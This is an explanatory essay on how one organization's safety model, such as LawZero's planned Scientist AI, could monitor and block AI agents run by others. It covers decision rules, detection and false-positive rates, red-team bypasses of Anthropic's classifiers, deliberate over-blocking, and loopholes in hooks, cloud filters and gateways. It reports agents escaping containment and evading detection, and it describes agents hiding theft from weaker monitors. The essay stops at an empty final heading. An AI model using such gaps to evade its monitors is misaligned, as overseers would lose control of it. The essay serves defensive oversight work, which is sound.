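# How one organization's safety AI could constrain AI systems run by others

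## What would it mean for one organization's safety model to constrain another's AI?

A safety model is an AI system that judges whether another AI's inputs, outputs or actions are dangerous. When its verdict can block them, engineers call it a guardrail. A company that builds a guardrail for its own AI can install it without anyone's permission, decide how strict to make it and pay for it. When the safety model and the AI belong to different organizations, the model protects only where somebody has installed it, and those who run the riskiest systems tend to have the least reason to do so. Some of these systems are AI agents, which take actions such as running commands or moving files instead of only answering questions. A bank that fears its own agent might wreck its records will happily pay for a guardrail, but a gang that uses an agent to break into banks will not. A company in a hurry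 to release a product falls somewhere between the two, since a guardrail delays actions and sometimes blocks harmless ones.

LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, plans an outside check of this kind. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched it in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, a system that estimates the probability that another AI's proposed action will cause harm. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio describes using it as a guardrail that rejects an agent's action if it is likely to cause harm. The Canadian outlet Be Giant, in *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), names Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini among the systems Scientist AI would monitor, and expects the first working products in 2027. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million. According to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026), the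 near-term aim is a tool that companies would attach to models they already have. But LawZero doesn't own Claude or Gemini, and it can't by itself make Anthropic, Google or their customers use the tool.

### From developer to user

An AI product usually passes through several organizations before anyone uses it. A developer trains the model, a compute provider (often a large cloud company) rents out the hardware it runs on, and a deployer adapts it to a purpose, such as handling insurance claims. The user in that case is a claims clerk. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that one chain can include several deployers, in sequence or side by side. No party knows the whole chain. Developers know how their models tend to fail but not what people will do with them. Deployers, who are often smaller and less technically able, adapt the models for the settings where harm occurs.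 Users know their own purposes best but may know nothing of faults further up the chain. An outside safety model also has only partial knowledge. A command that looks routine to the company hosting the model may alarm someone who knows which databases the deployer has connected to it.

"Chain" is a simplification. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a network, because the same organization often plays several parts. OpenAI, for example, does research, sells access to its models and runs its own chatbot, and some cloud companies train models too. The paper's automated search of more than 13,000 public documents found about 9,700 organizations with ties to one another. The true number is surely higher, since private deals don't appear in public documents and the search started from large model developers.

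Nobody could persuade that many organizations one at a time. Spreading the work over so many parties also makes it less clear who is responsible for what and makes quality controls harder to enforce, a problem that *AI Supply Chains* (2025) raised before agents were so widespread. But a few suppliers at the top of the network hold the scarce inputs, and an arrangement with one of them could cover a great many deployers at once. A control point is a place in the supply of AI where someone can see a system's activity or cut the system off, and most proposals for constraining other people's AI amount to choosing one.

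How a developer releases a model largely determines which control points exist. A hosted model stays on servers that its owner or a partner controls. Customers reach it through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests and receive answers, so every request passes a point where the host could put a safety model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately, alter it and remove any checks that came with it, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

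The distinction is not entirely sharp. Many deployers run open-weight models on rented machines, so a compute provider is still involved, although a company that rents out bare hardware does not ordinarily read what its customers compute. A host also has only a partial view of what a hosted agent does. The agent works in a loop in which the deployer's software sends the model a task, the model returns a command, and the software runs that command on the deployer's own systems and sends the result back with the next request. The host can read the text of each step but does not directly observe the command running.

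### Five links

Suppose a medical billing firm runs an agent on a hosted model, and a badly specified goal leads the agent to try to copy patient records to an outside server. For another organization's safety model to prevent this, five things have to go right.

A safety model can constrain another organization's AI system only if the system's activity passes through a point where the safety model is running. This requirement is called *reach*. A guardrail at the model's host receives the agent's commands, but it would receive nothing if the firm using the agent ran an open-weight model on its own machines.

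*Detection* means that the safety model flags the danger. Copying files to another server can look like a backup, so the model may miss the theft. A model tuned to miss nothing will produce more false positives, harmless actions that it flags as dangerous. In remarks published in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it checks. LawZero's theoretical work bears mainly on detection. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that their training method is unlikely to yield a predictor that systematically understates harm, though the argument does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Even a flawless predictor would not help a firm that had not connected it.

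The safety model also needs *authority*, meaning that its verdict obliges a person or company to stop even if they would rather carry on. If the billing firm has set the guardrail to write warnings to a log that nobody opens, the safety model has reach and has detected the theft, but the records are still stolen.

*Execution* means stopping the action in time, for example by blocking a command before it runs. An email to the compliance department the next morning would be too late, even if the department's rules are binding.

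The last link, *no substitute*, matters because a check has little force if the operator can switch to AI without it. The billing firm doesn't want to leak its patients' records, so it would probably not switch unless false positives drove it away. A thief who had rented the same agent would quickly try another host or download a model.

Because all five must hold, their probabilities multiply. The rates below are invented, chosen so that each link looks fairly strong taken alone.

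| Link | What has to be true | Invented rate | Cases left, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | The activity passes the safety model | 0.6 | 60 |
| Detection | The safety model flags the danger | 0.9 | 54 |
| Authority | The verdict binds someone | 0.8 | 43 |
| Execution | The action stops in time | 0.95 | 41 |
| No substitute | The operator cannot go elsewhere | 0.5 | 21 |

The product, 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.5, is about 0.21, so the arrangement stops only about a fifth of dangerous cases even though every link works at least half the time. A perfect detector, with a rate of 1 instead of 0.9, would raise the total only to about 0.23. Closing off most substitutes, which would raise the last rate from 0.5 to 0.9, would bring the total to about 0.37. Most research on safety models goes into detection, which is already one of the stronger links in this example.

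Multiplying the rates gives an exact result if each rate counts only the cases that survived the earlier links. If somebody measures each link separately over all cases, the product is right only when the links fail independently. There is good reason to doubt that they do, because the operators most likely to avoid the check are also the most likely to go elsewhere when it restricts them.

In a second invented example, half of the dangerous cases come from cooperative operators and half from evasive ones. The rates for "reach" and "no substitute" are both 0.9 for cooperative operators, but 0.3 and 0.1 for evasive ones. The averages are still 0.6 and 0.5, and the other three links are unchanged. The arrangement now stops about 55 percent of the cooperative operators' cases and 2 percent of the evasive operators' cases. The overall rate is 29 percent, which is better than before, but nearly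 all the protection goes to operators who wanted it. If the evasive operators' cases are also the worst ones, the overall rate greatly overstates how well the arrangement works.

### Where authority comes from

Authority is the only one of the five links that better engineering cannot supply. A safety model outputs a number or a label. Its builder can oblige others to act on that output only through the deployer's consent, a supplier's contract, a supplier's power to cut off service, or law.

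Consent is the easiest to get and to lose, because a deployer that chooses to install a guardrail can also choose to loosen or remove it. Ordinary business software already works this way. *Revenium launches Guardrails to block rogue AI calls* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a product that lets a company block its own staff's or agents' requests to an AI model before they reach the model's provider. The customer writes the rules and chooses between an alert and a block. This is only an analogy, since these rules concern spending and access to models, not danger, but the same limits would apply to a safety guardrail. The vendor cannot impose a rule that the customer does not want, and a request that bypassed the vendor's software would presumably meet no rule.

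A guardrail that requires the operator's consent can still do a good deal to prevent accidents. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, discusses incidents from the summer of 2026 in which agents escaped their containment, tried to evade detection and pursued goals that nobody had given them, including cyberattacks. An operator does not want its agent to do such things, so it has a reason to accept the guardrail, at least until the guardrail becomes a nuisance. Such a guardrail offers no protection when the operator itself intends the harm.

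A developer or cloud company could require customers by contract to use a safety model, so that a deployer who wants the service must accept the check. Suppliers' terms already affect what their customers can do. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) observes that a model's licensing terms affect how easily others can adopt or adapt it, and that bundled tools can lock customers in. Unlike a deployer that merely consents to the check, one that has signed a contract cannot drop it at will. But a contract binds only those who sign it, and a supplier has to find out about a breach before it can act. Contracts can also protect the customer against its supplier, for instance by limiting what the supplier may inspect.

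A supplier's power to cut off service rests on the customer's dependence and is distinct from its contractual rights, though the two often go together. Cen and colleagues write that dependencies create power, and that where resources are concentrated, a few actors can set the terms of access. A host can stop every agent running on an account by closing it, without first going to court. The strength of this threat depends on how hard it is for the customer to find a substitute. LawZero lacks this power because a company that declines its guardrail keeps its model and its servers. LawZero would have to rely on a supplier that has it.

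Of the four, only law can bind an operator who has refused the check and does not depend on a cooperative supplier. It can also bind the suppliers themselves. The European Union's AI Act already gives duties to different participants in the supply of AI. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system counts as its provider and takes on a provider's obligations. It also points out that recording a company as the owner of a deployed system does not by itself make it responsible for layers it cannot control. This would complicate any legal duty to use a safety model, because a deployer can hardly answer for a check that only the model's host can install. Law is also limited by territory, and courts usually act after the event, which is late when an agent completes its work in minutes.

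These bases can support one another. A legislature might require compute providers to demand a safety check in their contracts, and the providers might enforce that clause by closing the accounts of customers who ignore it. The statute would provide the legal authority, and the providers would enforce the requirement through their control of access to compute. Without the statute, providers could still cut customers off, but a provider that did so because of a false positive might have no right to under its own contract.

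## How does a safety model judge what another AI is about to do?

A company that must obey a safety model's verdict benefits only if the verdict is right. In the medical billing firm's case, the safety model has to decide whether the agent's command is a backup or a theft before the command runs. Most safety models in use today check for content that resembles known misuse. Scientist AI would instead estimate how much running the command raises the probability of a particular harm.

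### Scientist AI's decision rule

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the guardrail works. It first generates plausible readings of a safety rule written in ordinary language, since a rule such as "do not expose private data" can mean several things. It then estimates the probability that the other AI's proposed action violates at least one of those readings, and rejects the action if that probability is above a threshold.

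The 2026 safety case makes the comparison more exact. The designers name a harmful event H, for instance "patient records reach someone with no right to them". The predictor estimates the probability of H twice, once supposing that the action goes ahead and once supposing that the system abstains. It converts each probability *p* to log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and the guardrail withholds the action when

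log-odds of H if the system acts − log-odds of H if it abstains ≥ α,

where α is a threshold that the designers choose. Bengio and colleagues define this rule for the predictor's own answers, which the system either releases or withholds, but the same comparison works for an action that another AI proposes.

Suppose the predictor estimates a 2 percent chance of a leak if the billing agent's command runs and a 0.1 percent chance if it doesn't. The log-odds are about −3.9 and −6.9, so the excess is about 3.0, and the command multiplies the odds of a leak by about 20. The guardrail blocks the command if α is 2, which allows only about a sevenfold rise in the odds, but would let it run if α were 4.

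Because the rule compares odds, it responds to relative changes in risk. A rise from 0.001 to 0.02 percent also gives an excess of about 3.0, so the guardrail would block that action even though harm remains very unlikely. A rise from 30 to 60 percent gives only about 1.25, so the guardrail would allow that action at α = 2. To block it, designers would have to lower α for that harm or add a limit on the absolute probability.

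The rule also assumes that doing nothing is the safe default. A billing agent can usually wait, but an agent halfway through moving a hospital's database may cause harm by stopping. Bengio and colleagues say that such settings need separate analysis and a cautious fallback action. An outside organization often would not know which fallback is safe for a particular deployer.

Even a perfectly calibrated predictor would block many harmless actions under this rule. Of every 100 commands it correctly rates as 2 percent likely to cause harm, 98 would have been harmless. The designers accept these unnecessary blocks when they set α, but the deployer has to deal with them.

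### What the safety case proves

A guardrail is worse than useless if the predictor inside it has a goal and approves harmful actions that serve it. The safety case tries to show that LawZero's training method is unlikely to produce such a predictor. Training rewards the predictor only for explaining a fixed body of data and never for what happens after someone uses its predictions, a property the paper calls consequence invariance. The training data also separates "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people write without adopting their aims.

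The main theorem limits the probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor. A predictor is dangerous if its use over a whole deployment, even behind the guardrail, raises the log-odds of H by more than a set amount. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into bands by training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal ones. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training begins, and *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share. The probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is then at most *C* × *R*. With invented values of one in a billion for *R* and 1,000 for *C*, the limit would be one in a million.

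The proof takes only a few lines because it takes *C* as an assumption. The important question is whether *C* and *R* are really small, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can directly compute either in practice. It argues that *R* is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In its example, a guardrail checks a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 healthy users would take 100 wrong verdicts per user. If 1 percent of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10 to the power of −20,000. The theorem does not assume independence, and the paper offers the number only to give a sense of scale. The number is hard to accept even for that purpose, because a predictor that misjudges one manipulative conversation will probably misjudge many similar ones.

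The argument for a small *C* is that no training signal points toward the dangerous predictors, so training would concentrate on them only by accident. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors among trained ones, which would refute the claim if they found many but would not prove it if they found none.

The theorem concerns harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause. For the billing firm, one wrong verdict may be enough to lose the records, so the theorem provides little assurance. Bengio and colleagues also have to assume that an ideal predictor would keep the total risk acceptable, since the risks of many individually tolerable actions can add up to an intolerable one.

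LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that the case does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse by people, or larger agents built on top of the predictor. The paper itself also excludes adversarial queries, which are inputs designed to fool the predictor. These exclusions matter a good deal for a guardrail on other people's AI, because the guardrail would face hostile users every day. The design is also unfinished. The component that labels the training data is so far a list of requirements, not an algorithm, and neither the 2025 nor the 2026 paper reports a detection rate for a working guardrail.

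### Keeping up with the guarded model

Bengio wants a guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks because, according to the 2025 paper, the agent could otherwise easily get around it. For example, an agent that writes code too advanced for its guardrail to understand might hide a theft in a seemingly routine software update.

This is a demanding requirement for a small nonprofit. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) cites an estimate that the length of the tasks AI agents can finish unaided has been doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, a year after its release, a guardrail that had matched the best agents would face agents that could handle tasks about three times as long. LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant. Even with the Canadian and German money, it would struggle to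 train a new frontier model each time the large companies released one.

LawZero's short-term plan avoids that expense by fine-tuning an existing frontier model, which means training it further for the new task. This brings the guardrail close to parity at once, but LawZero then needs a company to let it fine-tune such a model, and that may be the same company whose agents it wants to check. If no company agrees, LawZero has to use the best open-weight model and accept whatever gap remains.

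Fine-tuning an existing model also gives up most of the theoretical case for safety. Bengio and colleagues want to train the long-term version from scratch because existing models learned by imitating people and pursuing rewards. A guardrail made from such a model might keep some tendencies that Scientist AI is supposed to lack, and the 2026 theorem would not cover it. For the next few years, LawZero will probably have to choose between a capable guardrail and one with theoretical guarantees.

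Safety models in use today do not meet the parity requirement, yet some work fairly well. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic guards its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model with a classifier made from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. That classifier has a much narrower job than Scientist AI would have. It screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the adversary is normally a person rather than the guarded model. Parity matters most when the guarded AI may be hiding something, which is the case Scientist AI's designers have in mind.

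### Safety models in use

Many safety models are classifiers that learn a fixed set of harm categories from labelled examples. *HaloGuard*, an open-weight model from July 2026, is typical. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the model's developers used a detailed list of policies to generate the training examples, but the model returns only "safe" or "unsafe" and the highest-scoring category. Software can act on this short answer immediately, but the classifier may miss harms outside its categories. For example, the classifiers of this type that Pramod and colleagues tested had no category for prompt injection, in which an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email or a web page.

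Other safety models read a written policy each time they run. OpenAI released two of them, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, in October 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes them as open-weight models that reason from a deployer's policy to label content. The deployer can change the rules by editing the text, without retraining the model. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), OpenAI also began supplying ready-written policies for other developers. This comes close to one organization's safety model working inside another's product, except that the deployer chooses the policy and can drop it.

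TechInformed reports that the smaller model fits on a graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can do better on some complex risks, and that the models can be too expensive or slow to run on everything.

Policy-reading models also have trouble with complicated policies. *SafePyramid* (2026) is a benchmark with three levels of difficulty. On its strictest per-policy score, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b got 38.6 on the easiest level, 2.0 on the middle one and 0.2 on the hardest. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, got 54.0, 35.3 and 12.9. More lenient scoring raises all of these numbers a great deal, but scores still fall from the easiest level to the hardest.

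Sometimes the text doesn't contain what the safety model needs to know. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes tests on answers to questions from refugees and asylum seekers. Guardrails that had only the text often approved claims they could not check, such as whether an aid organization existed, and they scored identical policies differently in English and Farsi. Giving them tools such as web search changed the evidence more often than the verdict, which stayed the same in 90 percent of cases. The billing firm's guardrail has a similar problem, because the text of a command doesn't show who owns the server it connects to.

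Frontier labs can give the classifiers they run on their own models access to those models' internals. Anthropic's system includes a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that Claude computes internally while it writes a reply. The probe adds almost no computation because Claude has to compute those numbers anyway. Another organization could use a probe only if the model's host gave it access to the internals, and it would need a new probe for each model.

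A lab can also decide how many harmless requests to sacrifice. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably benign, and it made this "safety margin" much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In biology, it expected many false positives and sent the blocked requests to a less capable model. Anthropic justified this on the grounds that misuse could be catastrophic. It later updated the safeguards, and the Fable 5.1 system card reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though the classifiers still trigger more often than with Opus 5. Anthropic bears the commercial cost of this caution itself, whereas an outside body that set the margin would be blocking requests from another company's customers.

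### Rare harms and false alarms

Suppose a host handles 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A safety model with a detection rate of 99 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent catches 99 of the 100. It also flags about 50,000 harmless requests, so only about one flag in 500 is correct. A perfect detection rate would catch one more harmful request, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.05 percent would remove about 45,000 false alarms.

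Published test scores can hide this problem because harmful cases are far more common in test sets than in real traffic. If half the cases in a test were harmful, more than 99 percent of the same safety model's flags would be correct. Pramod and colleagues therefore report the detection rate with false positives capped at 10 percent, rather than F1, a popular score that combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct and so changes with the mix of cases. Their measure is fairer for comparing monitors, but a host with 10 million requests a day could not operate at a 10 percent false-positive rate because it would get a million false alarms a day.

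Agents make the problem worse because one task can take hundreds of actions. If a guardrail wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of harmless actions, and its errors are independent, an agent that takes 200 harmless actions has a 63 percent chance of being wrongly blocked at least once. At an error rate of 0.05 percent, the chance is about 10 percent, which a deployer could probably tolerate, unlike 63 percent.

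A second, more careful check that examines only the flagged cases can remove most false alarms. *Agentic Security* (2026), which deals with AI tools for testing computer defences, shows that if the two stages make their mistakes independently, their detection rates multiply and so do their false-positive rates. If the second stage detects 95 percent of real dangers and wrongly confirms 1 percent of false alarms, it keeps 94 of the 99 real catches and 500 of the 50,000 false alarms, so about one remaining flag in six is real. At five minutes per flag, reviewing each day's remaining flags would take about six people working eight hours each, compared with more than 500 people without the second stage.

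This calculation doesn't hold if both stages come from the same model family, because such models tend to make mistakes on the same inputs. If the second stage confirmed 20 percent of the false alarms instead of 1 percent, 10,000 would remain. An outside safety model such as LawZero's guardrail could help, because it would probably make different mistakes from a host's own classifier, unless LawZero had fine-tuned it from the same company's model.

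LawZero could save money by running Scientist AI only on actions that a cheap classifier had flagged, but then Scientist AI would never check an agent clever enough to look harmless to the classifier. Checking every action with a highly capable model avoids this gap but costs far more.

Some published detection and false-positive rates depend on whether testers count a referral for review as a catch. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines a defence for agents that connect to outside tools. One run of the system detected 94.77 percent of attacks, with a false-positive rate of 11.70 percent, when referrals counted as catches. When only outright denials counted, those rates fell to 0.80 percent and 1.51 percent, so nearly all the protection depended on whoever handled the referrals.

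### Anthropic's two-stage system

The best published evidence on the computing load and refusal rate of such a system comes from Anthropic. In Anthropic's current design, the probe reads all traffic and sends about 5.5 percent of it to the classifier made from Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues ran this design in the background on real Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. It flagged 0.05 percent of queries for refusal. Since nearly all queries are presumably harmless, the false-positive rate cannot be much above that. At these rates, 10 million requests a day would lead to 550,000 second-stage checks and 5,000 refusals.

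Anthropic puts the added computing at about 1 percent. The first generation, in 2025, added 23.7 percent, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that surveys these systems. But *Exstill* also reports that OpenAI, which monitors all tool use by its Astra model for misaligned behaviour, describes the computing this takes as significant.

Anthropic tested the classifiers by paying people to look for ways around them, a practice called red-teaming. A bypass counted as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

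| System | Added computing (first generation = 100) | Serious bypasses found | Red-team queries | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading question and answer together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is clear, but the gain in robustness from the last step is much less certain. The final system's lower bypass rate is based on one discovery, compared with two or five for its predecessors, and Anthropic changed the bounties and questions between some rounds. Outside the bounty program, expert testers found methods that worked against the two-classifier version on all the target questions, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. These figures don't measure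 how often the systems detect ordinary misuse, and Anthropic's staff produced all of them on Anthropic's own models.

### Results from newer tests

Tests by other researchers show that a safety model's detection rate depends heavily on the harmless prompts used to calibrate it. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1 percent of 10,000 harmless prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. gpt-oss-safeguard then missed 162 of 344 harmful requests, a detection rate of 53 percent. When the researchers recalibrated it to flag 1 percent of a different harmless collection, it missed 270, and the rate fell to 22 percent. WildGuard, another open safety model, went from 177 misses to 258. A deployer whose ordinary traffic differs from the testers' could lose more than half of the protection it expected. The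 monitors also caught a larger share of the requests that the guarded model already refused than of those it answered, so adding a monitor helps less than its detection rate alone suggests.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026) has the newest figures for computer crime. Red-teamers tried to make a model carry out 88 harmful behaviours and succeeded at least once with 77 of them. A probe on the model's internal activity missed at least one success for only 16 behaviours. Language-model classifiers that read whole sessions flagged fewer of the successes, although the researchers evaluated them differently. On a separate set of 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless single requests, the classifiers did better than the probe wherever the false-positive rate had to stay below 10 percent, so a buyer who looked at only one of these tests could easily pick the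 wrong monitor.

A guardrail for agents' actions involves the same trade-off between missed attacks and false positives. In its default configuration, the guardrail in *Parallax* (2026) stopped 98.9 percent of test attacks with no false positives. Its strictest configuration stopped them all, but had a false-positive rate of 36 percent. The guardrail's evaluator receives the proposed action without the conversation or the task around it. This makes it hard for an attacker to manipulate, but also means it cannot tell whether an ambiguous action makes sense in context. All three attacks that the default configuration missed were ambiguous in this way.

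A monitor's accuracy also depends heavily on what it judges. Pramod and colleagues compared 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 agent transcripts, many of them partly simulated by another model. A score of 1 means a monitor always ranked harmful transcripts above harmless ones, and 0.5 means it did no better than chance. On prompt injections, monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.99, while those that judged the content of the conversation scored 0.52. The monitors that judged actions also scored 0.95 on tasks in which a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking steps. These results support LawZero's decision to judge proposed actions.

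The good scores don't measure timing, so Pramod and colleagues also checked whether the first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harm. All the monitors did poorly at this on the split-up tasks. For prompt injections, the interval was typically only two messages long, so a monitor that reads transcripts after the event, or waits for a slow second review, would usually be too late to prevent the harm. To be useful, the safety model has to judge an action after the agent proposes it and before any software carries it out, which is possible only if somebody has put the model at that point.

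## Where can an outside safety model be placed in front of someone else's AI?

When the billing firm's agent proposes to copy patient records, the command starts on servers run by the model's developer or by a cloud company that resells the model. It then travels to the firm's software, often through a program that handles all of the firm's AI traffic, and finally to the tool that does the copying. A safety model could stop the command at any of these places. These places differ in how much of the agent's activity reaches the safety model and in who can turn the check off.

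### On the developer's servers

A developer that hosts its own model can check every request and reply before passing it on. Anthropic runs its weapons classifiers this way, which lets the classifiers use a probe on Claude's internal activity. Customers can't remove such a check, but an outside organization needs the developer's permission to add one.

Anthropic now lets some customers place an outside safety model in front of Claude. Its inference hooks pause a request while a server of the customer's choice decides whether it may go ahead. *Inference hooks* (Anthropic, 2026) announced a beta version in August for Claude Enterprise, the company's plan for large organizations, and *Claude Enterprise Security Controls* (Digital Matters, 2026) dates the general release to November 5. Most customers use the hooks to stop employees from sending confidential data to Claude, but the server can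 run any software its owner likes, including a safety model. The server can also belong to an outside company such as Palo Alto Networks, which sells a product that receives the requests and decides whether to allow them.

Suppose an employee of the billing firm asks Claude to back up last month's invoices. According to Anthropic's *Inference hooks*, the technical guide to the feature, the check then works as follows:

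1. Anthropic sends the conversation to the firm's chosen server, with a signature that proves where it came from. The server answers "allow" or "deny". If it denies the request, Claude never receives it, and the employee gets a message with the reason.
2. If Claude responds with a command, such as one that copies files, Anthropic sends the command to the server and waits for another verdict before anything runs.
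3. When the command has run, its result goes back to Claude as part of a new request, and the server checks that request too.
4. Claude's final written answer goes to the employee unchecked.

Levi (2026), in *Claude Enterprise Inference Hooks*, a review on a security vendor's site, points out that the third step gives the server a chance to catch prompt injection, because the hidden instructions reach Claude through a tool's result. The second step is newer, and when Levi reviewed the beta in August, the hook checked only what went into the model.

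A false positive can be hard to get past. Every request carries the whole conversation, so a server that rereads all of it will block each later message until the employee edits or removes the one it flagged. If an agent were working overnight, nobody would be there to fix the message.

The server receives the text of the conversation, the commands, their results and any text that Anthropic can extract from attachments. It doesn't receive images, Claude's hidden reasoning or the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions for the model. It would therefore miss a screenshot of a patient database. The hooks work in Anthropic's own applications, such as its chatbot and its coding agent Claude Code. The larger gap is that they don't work for customers who reach Claude through the API, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, so they wouldn't check an agent that the billing firm had built on the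 API.

The customer can also turn enforcement off in about a minute. Anthropic's *Configure Inference hooks* describes ways to apply the check only partly. In shadow mode, the server receives requests and returns verdicts, but Anthropic blocks nothing. Administrators can also exempt employees with particular roles or check only a percentage of requests. At 20 percent, four out of five harmful turns in a conversation would go unchecked. Any later turn that was checked would include the earlier text, however, so the server might detect a theft after it had happened.

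Shadow mode lets a firm calibrate a safety model on its own traffic and count the model's false positives before they can disrupt anyone's work. But nothing requires the firm to leave shadow mode afterwards.

An outsider's safety model can therefore already block a frontier model, and the frontier model's own developer carries out the block. Enforcement is strong in this arrangement, but the safety model's authority depends entirely on the customer's consent. The arrangement was also unusual when it appeared. Levi wrote in August that no other frontier company allowed it, and that OpenAI's business version of ChatGPT only let activity be exported afterward.

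### In a cloud marketplace

Many deployers buy their models from a cloud company that sells those of several developers, so one filter there could cover them all. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, sells models from Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, Cohere and others through a service called Bedrock. Its optional filter, Bedrock Guardrails, looks for content such as hate speech, violence and attempts to manipulate the model, along with personal data and any topics the customer has forbidden. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* explains that the guardrail checks the prompt, then the model's reply, and substitutes a standard message if it blocks either one. But by default the guardrail runs only on requests that name it, so a programmer can use the model without it by leaving out the name.

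A company's administrators can close this gap for their own staff. In 2025, AWS introduced access rules that reject any request without the required guardrail (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI*). In April 2026, it began letting a company's central account apply one guardrail automatically to every Bedrock request from the company's other accounts (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*). The other accounts can't edit that guardrail, though the administrator can exempt particular models. If a team adds its own guardrail, the stricter rule applies.

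Programmers can tag the parts of a prompt that they want the guardrail to check, and anything they leave untagged may go unchecked. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) advises administrators to make the system ignore these tags, but the sample policy next to that advice applies them, so an administrator who copied it would leave this loophole open.

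Even with the tags ignored, the guardrail is compulsory only for the staff of a company that has chosen it. AWS itself imposes a separate abuse detection system on customers. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may suspend customers who break its terms or don't answer its questions. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, this detection runs offline on stored traffic, so it can lead to a suspension but can't stop a command in progress.

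Microsoft's marketplace, Foundry, assigns models a default guardrail that filters both prompts and replies. *Content filtering overview* says that the filtering covers all models Azure sells directly, except audio models. By default, it blocks content of medium or high severity in four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Customers can also create their own filters and attach them to particular deployments. Unlike AWS's central enforcement, which protects a company against its own careless teams, Microsoft's default protects customers who never think about safety settings.

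For agents, Foundry has separate checks on the user's request, the tool call, the tool's response and the final answer. Microsoft's documentation describes an agent that scans the request and the final answer for violence, but not the tool call or the tool's response. This agent could send violent content to a tool without triggering the filter, even though its administrator had turned on violence detection.

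Google's equivalent is Model Armor, which, according to Levi, screens traffic to Gemini Enterprise on Google's own infrastructure. Levi groups it with Bedrock Guardrails and Microsoft's Purview, which can block prompts containing sensitive data. In all three, the customer configures the filter but the cloud company evaluates the traffic. LawZero could plug Scientist AI into Anthropic's hook, but it could be used in one of these filters only if the cloud company adopted it.

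The marketplace filters also check for a narrower range of problems than Scientist AI would. Bedrock's personal-data filter might detect patients' names in a reply, but it could miss a command that copies a whole database, because the command need not contain any names.

### In the deployer's gateway

A gateway is a program that a deployer places between its own software and all the models it uses. It can check requests to several developers' models under one set of rules, including requests to an open-weight model running on the deployer's own machines, which neither a developer nor a marketplace can reach. The gateway can use another organization's safety model. The guide for agentgateway, one such program, shows how to apply Amazon's guardrail to models on any cloud or on the deployer's premises. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* also advertises the guardrail for use with OpenAI's models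 and Google's Gemini, so customers can already apply one company's safety filter to its competitors' models.

A gateway can give the safety model more text than Anthropic's hook does, because the deployer writes the system prompt and can send it to the safety model. LawZero would need only the deployer's permission to work at the gateway. But the deployer can switch the check off, and an employee who has a separate account with a model's host can bypass it. A careful deployer would make this harder by keeping the access keys on the gateway and blocking direct connections. Anthropic's hook is harder to avoid because it runs after the request has left the employee's computer, although an employee can still use a personal account or another company's chatbot.

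Some companies, such as TrueFoundry, make a gateway that also answers Anthropic's hooks, so a firm can apply the same checks to Claude's applications and to its own software. TrueFoundry's gateway denies a turn made up entirely of content types it doesn't recognize, but it allows unfamiliar categories of event, because repeated errors would make Anthropic stop calling it. If Anthropic introduced a new category of event to check, the gateway would approve everything in that category until TrueFoundry updated it.

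### At the tool call

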